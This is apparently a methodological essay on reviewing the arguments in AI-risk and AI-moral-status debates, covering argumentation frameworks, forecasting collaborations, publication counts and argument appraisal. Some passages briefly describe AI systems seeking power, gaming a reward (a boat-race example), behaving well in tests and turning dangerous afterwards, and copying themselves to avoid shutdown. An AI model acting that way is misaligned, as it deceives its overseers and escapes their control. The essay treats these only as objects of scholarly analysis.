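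The example uses four arguments from the debate about power-seeking. The first three come from Bales and colleagues, and the fourth is a slightly stronger version of something Carlsmith expects.

| Name | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Advanced AI systems will seek dangerous amounts of power, because power helps with almost any goal | – |
| Design | People create AI systems, so they can design ones that will not cause large-scale harm | Power |
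| Surprise | Designers may not foresee misbehaviour. One system trained to win a boat race learned to steer in circles collecting points | Design |
| Testing | Tests before deployment will reveal such problems | Surprise |

Under Dung's most cautious rule, we accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject everything those arguments attack, and then repeat with what remains. Nothing attacks Testing, so we accept it and reject Surprise. Nothing that remains attacks Design, so we accept it and, on these four arguments, reject Power, the worry about power-seeking.

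A fifth argument, Pretence, is that an AI system may behave well in tests and become dangerous afterwards. If Pretence attacks Testing and nobody answers it, every earlier result is reversed, so Pretence, Surprise and Power are accepted and Testing and Design are rejected. But a defender of testing can reply, as Carlsmith partly does, that only some systems would have a motive to pretend and that developers will be looking out for it. Testing and Pretence then attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the cautious rule accepts none of them.

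Dung also defined a more permissive rule. It accepts any set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together counter every attack from outside, as long as nothing more can be added without breaking these conditions. The example has two such sets. One contains Power, Surprise and Pretence, which is roughly the worried position, and the other contains Design and Testing, which is roughly the relaxed one. Presenting the debate this way would show readers that the disagreement depends on whether tests can catch a system that is pretending, which a list of three reasons on one side and two on the other would not show.

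An attack in Dung's framework either succeeds completely or fails, so the framework can't express the claim that tests will catch nine dangerous systems in ten. Carlsmith expects them to catch many, which is compatible with a serious risk from the rest. The framework also has no place for the premises inside an argument, or for support between arguments, so five independent arguments for a conclusion count for no more than one. Researchers have since developed versions with support, weights and internal structure, but someone must then supply the weights. An argument can also be accepted merely because nobody has answered it yet, which in a forum debate would favour whoever commented last.

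### Maps of the whole debate

People have tried to map the AI debate on a much larger scale. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram on the Alignment Forum that showed disputed hypotheses about AI alignment as boxes and the connections between them as arrows. It was meant to help researchers find out where they disagreed. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project expanded the diagram, and its members published a series of posts in 2021 and a summary report in 2022. They also built a software prototype so that users could enter probabilities for the hypotheses and see how the conclusions changed.

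The next step was to fill the model with experts' estimates, but no finished version with those estimates seems to have appeared, perhaps partly because of the work involved. If a hypothesis depends on *k* other yes-or-no hypotheses, a full model needs a probability for each combination of answers, or 2^*k* probabilities. An expert has to give four numbers for a hypothesis with two inputs and 32 for one with five. Carlsmith's chain needs six numbers in all because it follows only the path on which every answer is yes, so it doesn't show what happens on the other paths.

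A simpler version may be more realistic for reviewers. For each reason mention, they could record which claim it supports or attacks and whether the author thinks it is enough by itself. These two additions to the existing coding scheme need no probabilities and would let readers reconstruct the table of objections above. Anyone who wanted a full map could build one from the published codes.

### Which premises divide people

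A map shows where people could disagree, but most readers also want to know where they do. A crux is a claim in a disagreement that would change someone's conclusion if it were settled. The most thorough search for cruxes about AI risk is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out what divided them and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

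It followed a tournament in which the institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the case for AI risk, so the institute planned the new project to allow much more contact.

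It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project and employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

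The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned participants' estimates. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the groups either, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

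To look for cruxes, participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions that events would settle, usually by 2030. They turned the 33 most promising into quick forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and four of those into longer forecasts that took about an hour each. They judged a question by how much its answer could be expected to move people's estimates of the risk. A question therefore scores badly if the event would greatly raise people's estimates but almost certainly won't happen. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, a participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The participant would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. These average out at the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they must if the participant is consistent, but the question is informative because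 the two estimates are far apart.

One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who generally wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and its absence would somewhat reassure the concerned participants. For the typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That is only 5% of the disagreement, but it was the largest reduction for any question of this kind.

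The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. The concerned participants' estimates depended largely on progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' depended on lethal technologies and on AI systems visibly seeking power. A breakthrough in alignment might reassure the concerned group without much effect on the sceptics, who had never been very worried about alignment. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux for either group.

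Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, which is close to Carlsmith's first premise. The median estimates were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last three are close to Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises.

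The definition of catastrophe accounts for some of the gap. It is narrower than Carlsmith's, since a world in which AI systems held all the power but billions of people lived on in comfort would not count. When the question was instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned. The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. The typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. The disagreement is therefore large for an official planning for this century, but might not be for a philosopher interested in humanity's whole future.

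The project had 22 participants, whom the institute picked because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common these views are. The lack of change in their beliefs is less unusual than it may seem. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the surveyed scholars from other adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

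### What later work adds

A difference in accuracy between the groups' short-term forecasts might have helped readers decide whom to trust about the long term. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, scored the 38 questions from the earlier tournament that had resolved by then. Everyone had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

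That favours the specialists on the pace of AI. But over all the settled questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of existential risk. The sceptics in the collaboration could also accept the correction about pace and keep most of their position, because they already expected very capable AI this century. More of the tournament's questions, and most of the cruxes, will be settled in 2030.

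Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the dividing premises without bringing anyone together. They had language models extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. In a version revised in September 2026, they report 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. In 76% of cases, the models had to infer at least one unstated premise.

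They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk, found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions conflicted, and had the models identify the premises that clashed. They separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks that catastrophic risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found three root disagreements between them: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the historical pattern of inventing countermeasures applies to such failures. Four other disagreements followed from the one about gradual progress, but a plain list of reasons would have shown them as separate points.

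| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

So the podcast's guests disagreed mostly about how things work and what will happen, and less about present facts or what would be good. Koçak and colleagues note that this fits the results of the adversarial collaboration. More cautiously, they suggest that knowing the roots of a disagreement may mainly help observers rather than the speakers themselves. Their evidence comes from the guests of one podcast, and models had to fill in many of the premises. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. Values are among the premises that speakers most often leave unstated, so the low figure for values depends heavily on how accurately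 the models filled them in.

A root disagreement is also not necessarily a crux in the institute's sense. Koçak and colleagues did not measure how much settling it would change a speaker's conclusion, and someone would have to ask the speakers to find out. Language models may help draft the questions. The prompts in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instruct a model to break a forecasting question into four to eight smaller ones and pick out the ones reasonable forecasters would disagree on.

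Comparing premises will miss one source of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues found. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting. The sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants tended to start from the many species that died out after humans arrived. A sceptic of this kind could find no fault with any of Carlsmith's six premises and still give the conclusion a probability far below 5%. Reviewers who want to record that objection need a place on the map that is not attached to any one premise.

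## Counting publications and mentions, with moral status as the example

Once reviewers have sorted the reasons in a literature, they can count how often each one appears and how many publications take each side. Readers remember such figures, but a reason may be common because it is good or because a few people keep repeating it.

A large count of this kind already exists for the debate about moral status. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) asked whether scholars tend to believe that robots, AI programs, simulated beings and other artificial entities warrant moral consideration. The question is factual, but its answer is a tally of scholars' conclusions, not a list of their reasons.

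In August and September 2020 they searched four academic databases and the first 200 Google Scholar results for each search. Their ten searches fell into three groups: rights (such as "robot rights"), moral consideration (such as "moral patient", a being to whom others can owe something), and suffering (such as "mind crime", harm to minds simulated inside a computer). They screened 2,692 items, including duplicates, and kept 294. They excluded items that mentioned the topic only briefly and anything not in an academic format, such as newspaper opinion pieces and blog posts.

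They then scored each author's position from 1 (a forceful argument against moral consideration) to 5 (a forceful argument in favour). They could score 192 of the 294 items. Many of the others reported psychology experiments or summarised other people's views. The mean score was 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.86. Harris and Anthis took this as a sign of "widespread, albeit not universal" agreement that some artificial entities may deserve moral consideration one day, or even deserve it now. Scores differed little between countries, ethical frameworks and most disciplines, but items by computer scientists and engineers averaged only 2.6.

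Harris and Anthis were not neutral scorers. Both worked at the Sentience Institute, and Anthis had co-written a paper that called widening humanity's moral circle a promising strategy for influencing the far future. Their article reports no check by a second scorer, but they published a summary of every item and all their scores, so anyone can examine how they reached the mean.

### What the mean measures

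Quite different positions received similar scores. The table below covers works by John Basl, Kate Darling, Robert Sparrow, Brian Tomasik and Joanna Bryson. It draws on the summaries in the review's appendix, which the Sentience Institute hosts.

| Work | Argument | Could an AI system matter for its own sake? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basl, 2014 | Present machines have no interests that count morally, but conscious ones would | Yes, in the future | 4 |
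| Darling, 2016 | The law could protect robots because people respond to them as if they were alive | Leaves this open | 4 |
| Sparrow, 2020 | Cruelty to a robot is a real vice, even if it never leads to cruelty to people or animals | Leaves this open | 4.5 |
| Tomasik, 2014 | Present programs that learn from rewards have a very small degree of moral importance | Yes, already | 5 |
| Bryson, 2018 | People could build AI systems to which they would owe something, but should not | Possibly, but nobody should build one | 1 |

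Darling and Sparrow raise the mean, although neither holds that a robot's own interests count. Bryson lowers it, although she accepts that we could build AI systems with moral claims on us. She argues that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". Harris and Anthis use "moral consideration" in a sense that does not necessarily imply that an entity has intrinsic moral value. The mean of 3.8 therefore can't show that most of these authors think AI systems could have moral status. To find that out, a reviewer would have to score that view separately and record whether each author was writing about present or future systems.

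The mean also leaves out everyone who wrote nothing on the subject. Harris and Anthis point out that their searches could find only scholars who thought it worth at least a passing mention. Someone who finds robot rights absurd usually writes about something else. If only 77 such people had each published one article that scored 1, the mean would have fallen from 3.8 to 3, the middle of the scale.

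Other sceptics did write about the subject, but in different words from the search terms. Bryson's "Robots Should be Slaves" argues against moral consideration for present robots and against building robots that can suffer. The searches therefore missed it, although other authors had cited it 183 times. Adding it with a score of 1 would lower the overall mean only from 3.80 to 3.79. The omission matters more for the computer scientists, whose mean would fall from 2.64 to 2.53.

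That mean is fragile because it depends on so few publications. The appendix lists 30 items under computer science or engineering, some of them shared with other disciplines, but scores only 14 of them. Three of those 14 are by Bryson, alone or with colleagues, and scored 1, 1 and 1.5. Without them the mean is 3.05. Two more are by Roman Yampolskiy, who also wrote two of the surveys of AI risk sceptics. In 2013 he argued that machines should have no rights because they cannot feel pain, which scored 1, and in 2017 that computers are already at least rudimentarily conscious, which scored 4.5. If each lead author counts once, with their scores averaged, the mean for computer science is 2.9. That is still well below 3.8, so these authors probably do differ from the rest, but 11 lead authors cannot show what computer scientists in general believe. Harris and Anthis add that technical researchers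 may not disagree with supporters of moral consideration, and may just be working on other things.

Weighting publications by their influence would not fix the count. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* accounts for 2,513 of the 8,505 citations to the 294 items, or 30%. It discusses simulated minds that suffer in a single chapter, and most people who cite it presumably do so for its argument about the dangers of AI.

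### The literature by 2026

Harris and Anthis knew their count would soon be out of date. In July 2021, a month before they published it, a Google Scholar search for "robot rights" returned 152 results for that year. Much of the discussion has since moved from robots to language models, and some people now study the question full-time. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ researchers on it, and new organisations such as Eleos AI and Reciprocal Research specialise in it. The results of this work are scattered across journals, preprints, blog posts and unpublished manuscripts.

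Sceptics also have more reason to speak up now that AI companies take the question seriously. Suleyman's essay is one example. Another is *The Rights Monster*, a working paper of November 2026 in which Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that legal personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". Sandle (2026) reports in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* that the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismissed the idea of conscious chatbots that same month. Philosophers have also argued over whether a machine could receive a soul. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, Brian Cutter holds that if the Church is right that souls are immaterial, a machine sufficiently like a human could suitably receive one, and Bálint Békefi replies that functioning like a human is not enough.

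On the other side, Berg (2025) argues in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) take a position in between in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They combined many pieces of evidence into a probability and found that the evidence counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively.

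A team that repeated the 2020 searches might miss much of this. None of the ten searches included "consciousness", "personhood" or "welfare", and the rule about academic formats would exclude Suleyman's essay. If the team updated the terms and admitted essays, the mean might well fall simply because more sceptics are writing. A reader comparing the two means could then conclude that scholars had turned against AI moral status, even if nobody had changed their mind.

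### Why mentions are not independent evidence

Publications can repeat one another, and counting them treats each repetition as independent evidence. Similarly, three witnesses who place a suspect near a burgled house provide only one sighting if two of them are just repeating what the third told them.

The most obvious repetition comes from David Gunkel, who wrote or co-wrote 14 of the 294 items, ten of which have scores. He is a leading advocate of what Harris and Anthis call the social-relational approach, on which an entity's moral standing depends on how people relate to it in practice instead of on its inner properties. Of the 23 items the appendix lists under this approach, 16 have Gunkel or Mark Coeckelbergh as lead author, so the school is smaller than the number of items makes it look. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which surveys the same debate five years later, still relies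 mainly on Gunkel, Coeckelbergh and John Danaher. The extreme scores also come from few people. Tomasik wrote three of the seven items that scored 5, and Bryson wrote two of the five that scored 1. The appendix notes that Bryson's two items seem to make the same argument.

Authors who have never met can also rely on the same premise. *Artificial Persons* (2026) observes that advocates and sceptics of AI moral status largely agree to approach the question through sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Suppose a hundred papers argue that AI systems could have moral status because they could be sentient, and another hundred argue that they could not because they could never be sentient. If moral status does not depend on sentience, all 200 papers rest on the same mistaken premise.

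A simple formula shows how quickly repetition reduces the value of a count. Suppose *n* authors each estimate the same quantity, such as the probability that AI systems will be sentient by 2050. Each estimate contains an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two authors have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one author's mistake reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same mistake. The variance of the average of their estimates is

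*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of *v* ÷ *m*. If we set the two equal and solve for *m*, we get the effective number of independent sources:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The *n* authors count as *n* independent sources when *r* is 0 and as one when *r* is 1. A correlation of 0.8 seems a reasonable guess for Gunkel's ten scored items, which gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent sources. The table applies the formula to larger groups, including the 192 scored items.

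| Number of sources | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 192 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Any number, however large | at most 20 | at most 5 | at most 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, too weak for most readers to notice, makes 192 publications equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The last row gives the limit of this number as publications increase, which is 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation. Once a literature is large, more publications from the same circle add almost nothing, but one author from outside it can add a good deal.

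Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 authors share a funder, an employer or a forum and on average give a 30% chance that some future AI system will be sentient by a certain date. Ten other authors, with no connection to the 40 or to each other, give 10% on average. The plain average of all 50 is 26%. If the errors of the 40 have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.3), or about 3.1 independent sources, while the other ten authors count as ten. Weighting the two averages by 3.1 and 10, much as a clinical reviewer gives more weight to precise studies, lowers the combined estimate to about 15%.

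Ties of this kind are easy to find in the current literature. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites three works for the view that a realistic possibility of subjective experience in an AI system calls for precautions. One has ten authors, including Jonathan Birch, and another is a book by Birch. Two of his co-authors on the first, Sebo and David Chalmers, also co-wrote *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Four of the Digital Consciousness Model's six authors work at Rethink Priorities. The model's lead author, Derek Shiller, spoke at the same summit in February 2026 as Cameron Berg and Robert Long, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. Longview, a funder, offers grants and fellowships to people in the field.

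None of this shows that these authors are wrong or that they copy each other. Berg and Shiller spoke at the same event but emphasised quite different things. Sceptics have ties as well, and people whose employers sell AI systems may share an interest in denying that those systems have any moral claims on them. Authors may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. Counting them then adds little to that evidence, which readers would do better to examine directly.

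Nobody can look up the value of *r* for a literature. Reviewers could record each author's employer, funders and main forum, group the publications accordingly, and report the effective number for a low and a high value of *r*. At the least, they could report how many different people gave a reason as well as how many publications did. For the social-relational approach, this would show readers that 23 publications came from nine lead authors.

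### When readers take frequency for strength

Harris and Anthis report that sentience or consciousness seems to be the condition for moral consideration that authors mention most often. Others mention autonomy, rationality, dignity or self-control. The count measures only how popular each condition is, but an official who reads it in a review could easily conclude that sentience is the right one.

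Sofaer and Strech at first thought that readers of their own review were unlikely to make this mistake, since authors who gave the same common reason disagreed about what it implied and how persuasive it was. But they later conceded that a reason could be common, and supported by every author who mentions it, and still be invalid. Some reasons may be prominent only because they are well publicised, perhaps by people with a conflict of interest. Sofaer and Strech therefore wanted researchers to test whether a warning works. If it doesn't, they would give policymakers a shorter list of strong reasons.

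A reviewer who shortens the list to valid reasons will drop a potentially strong one if every published version of it is badly argued, and policymakers will never learn of it. Sofaer and Strech wanted the research on warnings to help decide whether the risk of invalid reasons misleading policymakers is worse than the risk of policymakers missing a good reason that nobody has yet argued well.

Birchley and Ives consider it unrealistic to expect warnings to work, because a list of short summaries gives readers little to go on except the counts. They base this on general research into how people reason when they lack information, so their claim about readers of reviews remains a prediction. It is plausible, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to judge a statement truer after seeing it more than once. But reading that a reason has 96 mentions is not the same as encountering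 it 96 times, and an official who knows how lobbying works might discount a popular reason without a warning.

Researchers could test the prediction cheaply by asking several hundred officials to rate the strength of the same ten reasons for and against AI moral status. One group would see the list without counts, a second would see a count beside each reason, and a third would see the counts and a warning. The counts would be assigned at random, so one official might see 90 mentions for sentience and 4 for dignity, while another saw the reverse. If officials in the second group gave higher ratings to reasons with higher counts, the counts would be the cause. The third group would show how much of that effect a warning removes. A fourth group could see the number of different authors instead of the number of mentions, to test whether this better count influences ratings less.

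### Asking people instead of counting papers

A survey avoids some of these problems, because it can reach people who would never write about the subject and it counts each person once, however much they have published. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, along with 825 US adults chosen to resemble the population. They asked some respondents for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by given dates. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives and feels things, such as sights, sounds, pleasure and pain. The table shows the median answers and the median probability that no such AI system will ever exist.

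| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Already in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The medians don't show how widely people disagreed. The researchers' mean for 2024 was 12%, far above the median of 1%, so a minority must have thought it quite likely that such a system already existed.

In the review, publications by computer scientists were much less favourable than the rest. In the survey, AI researchers' forecasts did not differ significantly from the public's, and the researchers were less inclined to say that AI would never have subjective experience. These results are compatible, because someone can expect AI systems to have experiences and still oppose giving them rights. But they suggest that the low score from 14 publications is a poor guide to whether people who build AI think a machine could have a mind.

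The survey also covered separately some questions that a single score from 1 to 5 combines. Both researchers and the public were split on whether people should protect an AI system's welfare for its own sake if it had subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public. Sebo, who co-wrote the survey, has argued that a realistic chance is enough. Most respondents apparently require much more confidence than that, so people would still disagree to some extent about how to treat AI systems even if they agreed on how likely the systems are to be conscious.

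Only 6.2% of the 9,407 researchers who received the invitation took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so people who find machine consciousness absurd had no special reason to decline. This is an advantage over a count of publications, whose authors all chose the subject. But the other 94% may differ from those who took part in ways that nobody can check, and the answers date from before the models that people use today.

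Wording affects survey results, just as search terms affect the results of reviews. Harris and Anthis found five earlier papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future, and agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%, depending partly on the question and on who answered it. Dreksler and colleagues asked other respondents for the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. Respondents could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts too early. They also suspect that a definition with more emphasis on pleasure and pain would have drawn more sceptical answers.

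AI researchers may not be the right experts either, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists for comparison. They note that philosophers and other expert groups gave broadly similar answers in earlier surveys, judging subjective experience in AI unlikely now but possible later.

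Respondents' errors, like authors' errors, are not independent. AI researchers have similar training and read much of the same news, and most have no special evidence about consciousness. If the correlation between their errors is only 0.05, the 582 respondents count as about 19 independent sources on whether AI systems will have subjective experience. Each answer still counts in full as evidence of what AI researchers believe, and the main uncertainty there is what the people who never replied believe.

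## Judging which arguments and premises deserve belief

An official who has a list of the arguments about AI, with or without counts, still has to decide which of them to believe. Reviewers of reasons can skip quality appraisal, since they only have to show that someone published a reason. Sofaer and Strech call this advantage "merely pragmatic", because readers still need information on quality. Skipping appraisal leaves the hardest part of the work to readers, who usually have less time and training for it. Mertz (2019), in *How to tackle the conundrum of quality appraisal in systematic reviews*, adds that readers who don't know the field may not notice that an argument is one-sided or fallacious.

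### Scoring whole publications

McCullough and colleagues did appraise the seven publications in their review of hidden medication. They gave each one 0, ½ or 1 on five items and added up the results:

- whether it states a focused question
- whether its authors searched the literature and described the search clearly
- the quality of its ethical analysis and argument
- whether it reaches a clear conclusion
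- whether it explains clearly how to apply the conclusion in the clinic

Only one of the five items concerns the argument itself. A paper with a clear question, search, conclusion and clinical advice but a hopeless argument would score 4, while a short essay that argues superbly for a clear answer to a clear question, but has no literature search or clinical advice, would score 3.

For the item about argument, McCullough and colleagues used one number to score both validity and soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Sofaer and Strech ask what score a valid argument with a false premise should get, or a publication that presents some reasons well and others badly. Two reviewers could easily give different answers. The Cochrane handbook advises clinical reviewers against summary scores of this kind. Scoring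 validity and soundness separately would avoid part of the problem, but reviewers would still have to find out whether the premises are true. That may take a research project of its own, and people can reasonably disagree about moral premises.

Birchley and Ives object that McCullough and colleagues based the scale on earlier criteria that gave credit for using established concepts, such as the "four principles" of medical ethics. These approaches to ethics are controversial, and an author who rejects them would lose marks. Bareis and colleagues, who distrust explicit probability estimates, would likewise lose marks on an AI safety checklist that rewarded them.

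### Stand-ins for quality, and tests of content

Mertz treats McCullough and colleagues' score as an example of one of three possible strategies, that of checking how well a text reports what its author did. This suits clinical trials, because readers need a full report to judge the data. But an ethics article may contain a dozen arguments, some of which its author rejects, and the best argument in the literature may appear in a badly organised article. Such checklists also tend to follow the conventions of journal articles and analytical philosophy, which puts books and other philosophical traditions at a disadvantage.

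Another strategy is to judge quality by a proxy, such as peer review or an academic publisher's reputation. This is quick, and Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans did it in their review of conscientious objection. But peer review is an unreliable filter, and a referee who accepts an article has not approved every argument in it. Mertz also finds this strategy inconsistent when reviewers say they only want to describe the literature, since self-published books and reports contain arguments too.

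Of the three strategies, Mertz prefers testing the content of each argument. Reviewers would ask whether a deductive argument is valid, how strongly the evidence in an inductive argument supports its conclusion, and how well an argument to the best explanation explains the facts. They could also look for known fallacies and counterexamples. But reconstructing an argument fairly takes a long time, and people then disagree about whether it is good. In 2019 Mertz knew of no worked-out method of this kind for reviews, and concluded that none of the three strategies solves the problem in general.

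Some evidence suggests that a better form would not produce agreement. In *Appraising qualitative research for inclusion in systematic reviews* (Dixon-Woods, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), six reviewers used three methods to appraise 12 papers about support for breast-feeding: their own unprompted judgement, a framework from the UK Cabinet Office, and a checklist called CASP. Agreement on whether to include a paper was only slight (kappa 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). The two structured methods did not seem to produce more agreement than unprompted judgement, though they made reviewers more explicit about their reasons. Reviewers were often torn between how useful a paper's findings might be and how well the research was done or reported.

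*Exploring How People With Intellectual Disabilities Experience the Therapeutic Alliance* (2026), a review that used the same checklist, reports disagreement on only four of 230 CASP ratings. Chance does not explain this, because even if each rater had answered "yes" nine times in ten, kappa would still be about 0.9. The reviewers probably agreed more because they answered narrow questions, such as whether a paper states its aims clearly, while Dixon-Woods and colleagues' reviewers had to reach an overall verdict. Both studies concern interviews and similar research, where reviewers can ask about methods, so agreement on the quality of arguments could well be lower. Still, the contrast is a reason to ask reviewers narrow questions.

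### Whether appraising an argument is just arguing

Birchley and Ives doubt that better questions would help. They say that a reviewer who uses the tools of argument to judge an argument is simply making a critical argument, so a reviewer who appraises content takes a side from the start.

Reviewers can judge whether an argument is valid without taking a side. Suppose an author argues that an aligned model would behave well in tests, that this model behaves well in tests, and that it is therefore aligned. The argument is invalid because a misaligned model might also behave well in tests. An optimist and a pessimist about AI can agree on that without settling their other disagreements.

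The author may reply that good behaviour was only supposed to make alignment more likely. How much more likely depends on how often misaligned models pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models are aligned and that 95% of those pass. If 20% of misaligned models pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 50% to 83%. If 90% pass, the probability rises only to 51%. A reviewer who calls the argument strong or weak must therefore have a view on how often tests catch misaligned models, which is a large part of what optimists and pessimists disagree about. Birchley and Ives are right that this appraisal is itself an argument, but experiments can help to settle it.

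Birchley and Ives's strongest point is that a bad argument may be bad in an interesting way, and if reviewers remove it at the start, nobody else can analyse it. Mertz largely avoids this problem by moving the appraisal to the end, when reviewers have already recorded every argument and can print a judgement beside each one. Birchley and Ives reply that this removes a distinctive step of a systematic review. But that objection only concerns whether the method should be called a systematic review, and an official who sees both the argument and the judgement is better informed than one who sees only the argument.

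### Arguments for one's own side

If appraisal involves arguing, a reviewer's opinions may influence the grades. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes two experiments on this. Participants reported how far they believed eight political claims and rated the quality of arguments about them, which the researchers had written to be either good or bad. Participants could tell good arguments from bad, but whether an argument agreed with their beliefs affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. The result was the same when half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

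The figure of three depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments, since a larger difference in quality would have had a larger effect. According to PsyPost, they checked this difference on 49 people, mostly Democrats. Participants rated short political arguments, and professional reviewers with a coding guide might do better. But choosing open-minded reviewers may not be enough. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023) reports that open-minded thinking is associated with lower levels of most cognitive biases but is almost unrelated to myside bias, the bias at issue here.

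Some of this bias comes from being consistent. The conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever all its premises are, so it is inconsistent to think the premises are more likely to all be true than the conclusion is. A sceptic who thinks an AI takeover has a 1% chance of happening must therefore think there is at most a 1% chance that the premises of a given valid argument for it are all true, while someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 80% can consistently find the same argument convincing. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* develops a fuller model of this kind and finds that favouring one's own side can be rational under certain conditions.

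A private reader can reasonably doubt an argument because its conclusion seems unlikely, but a sceptical reviewer who marks it down for that reason can mislead the review's readers. If an official treats the low mark as fresh evidence against the conclusion, the reviewer's starting opinion counts twice. Reviewers can reduce this danger by grading each premise only on the evidence for that premise.

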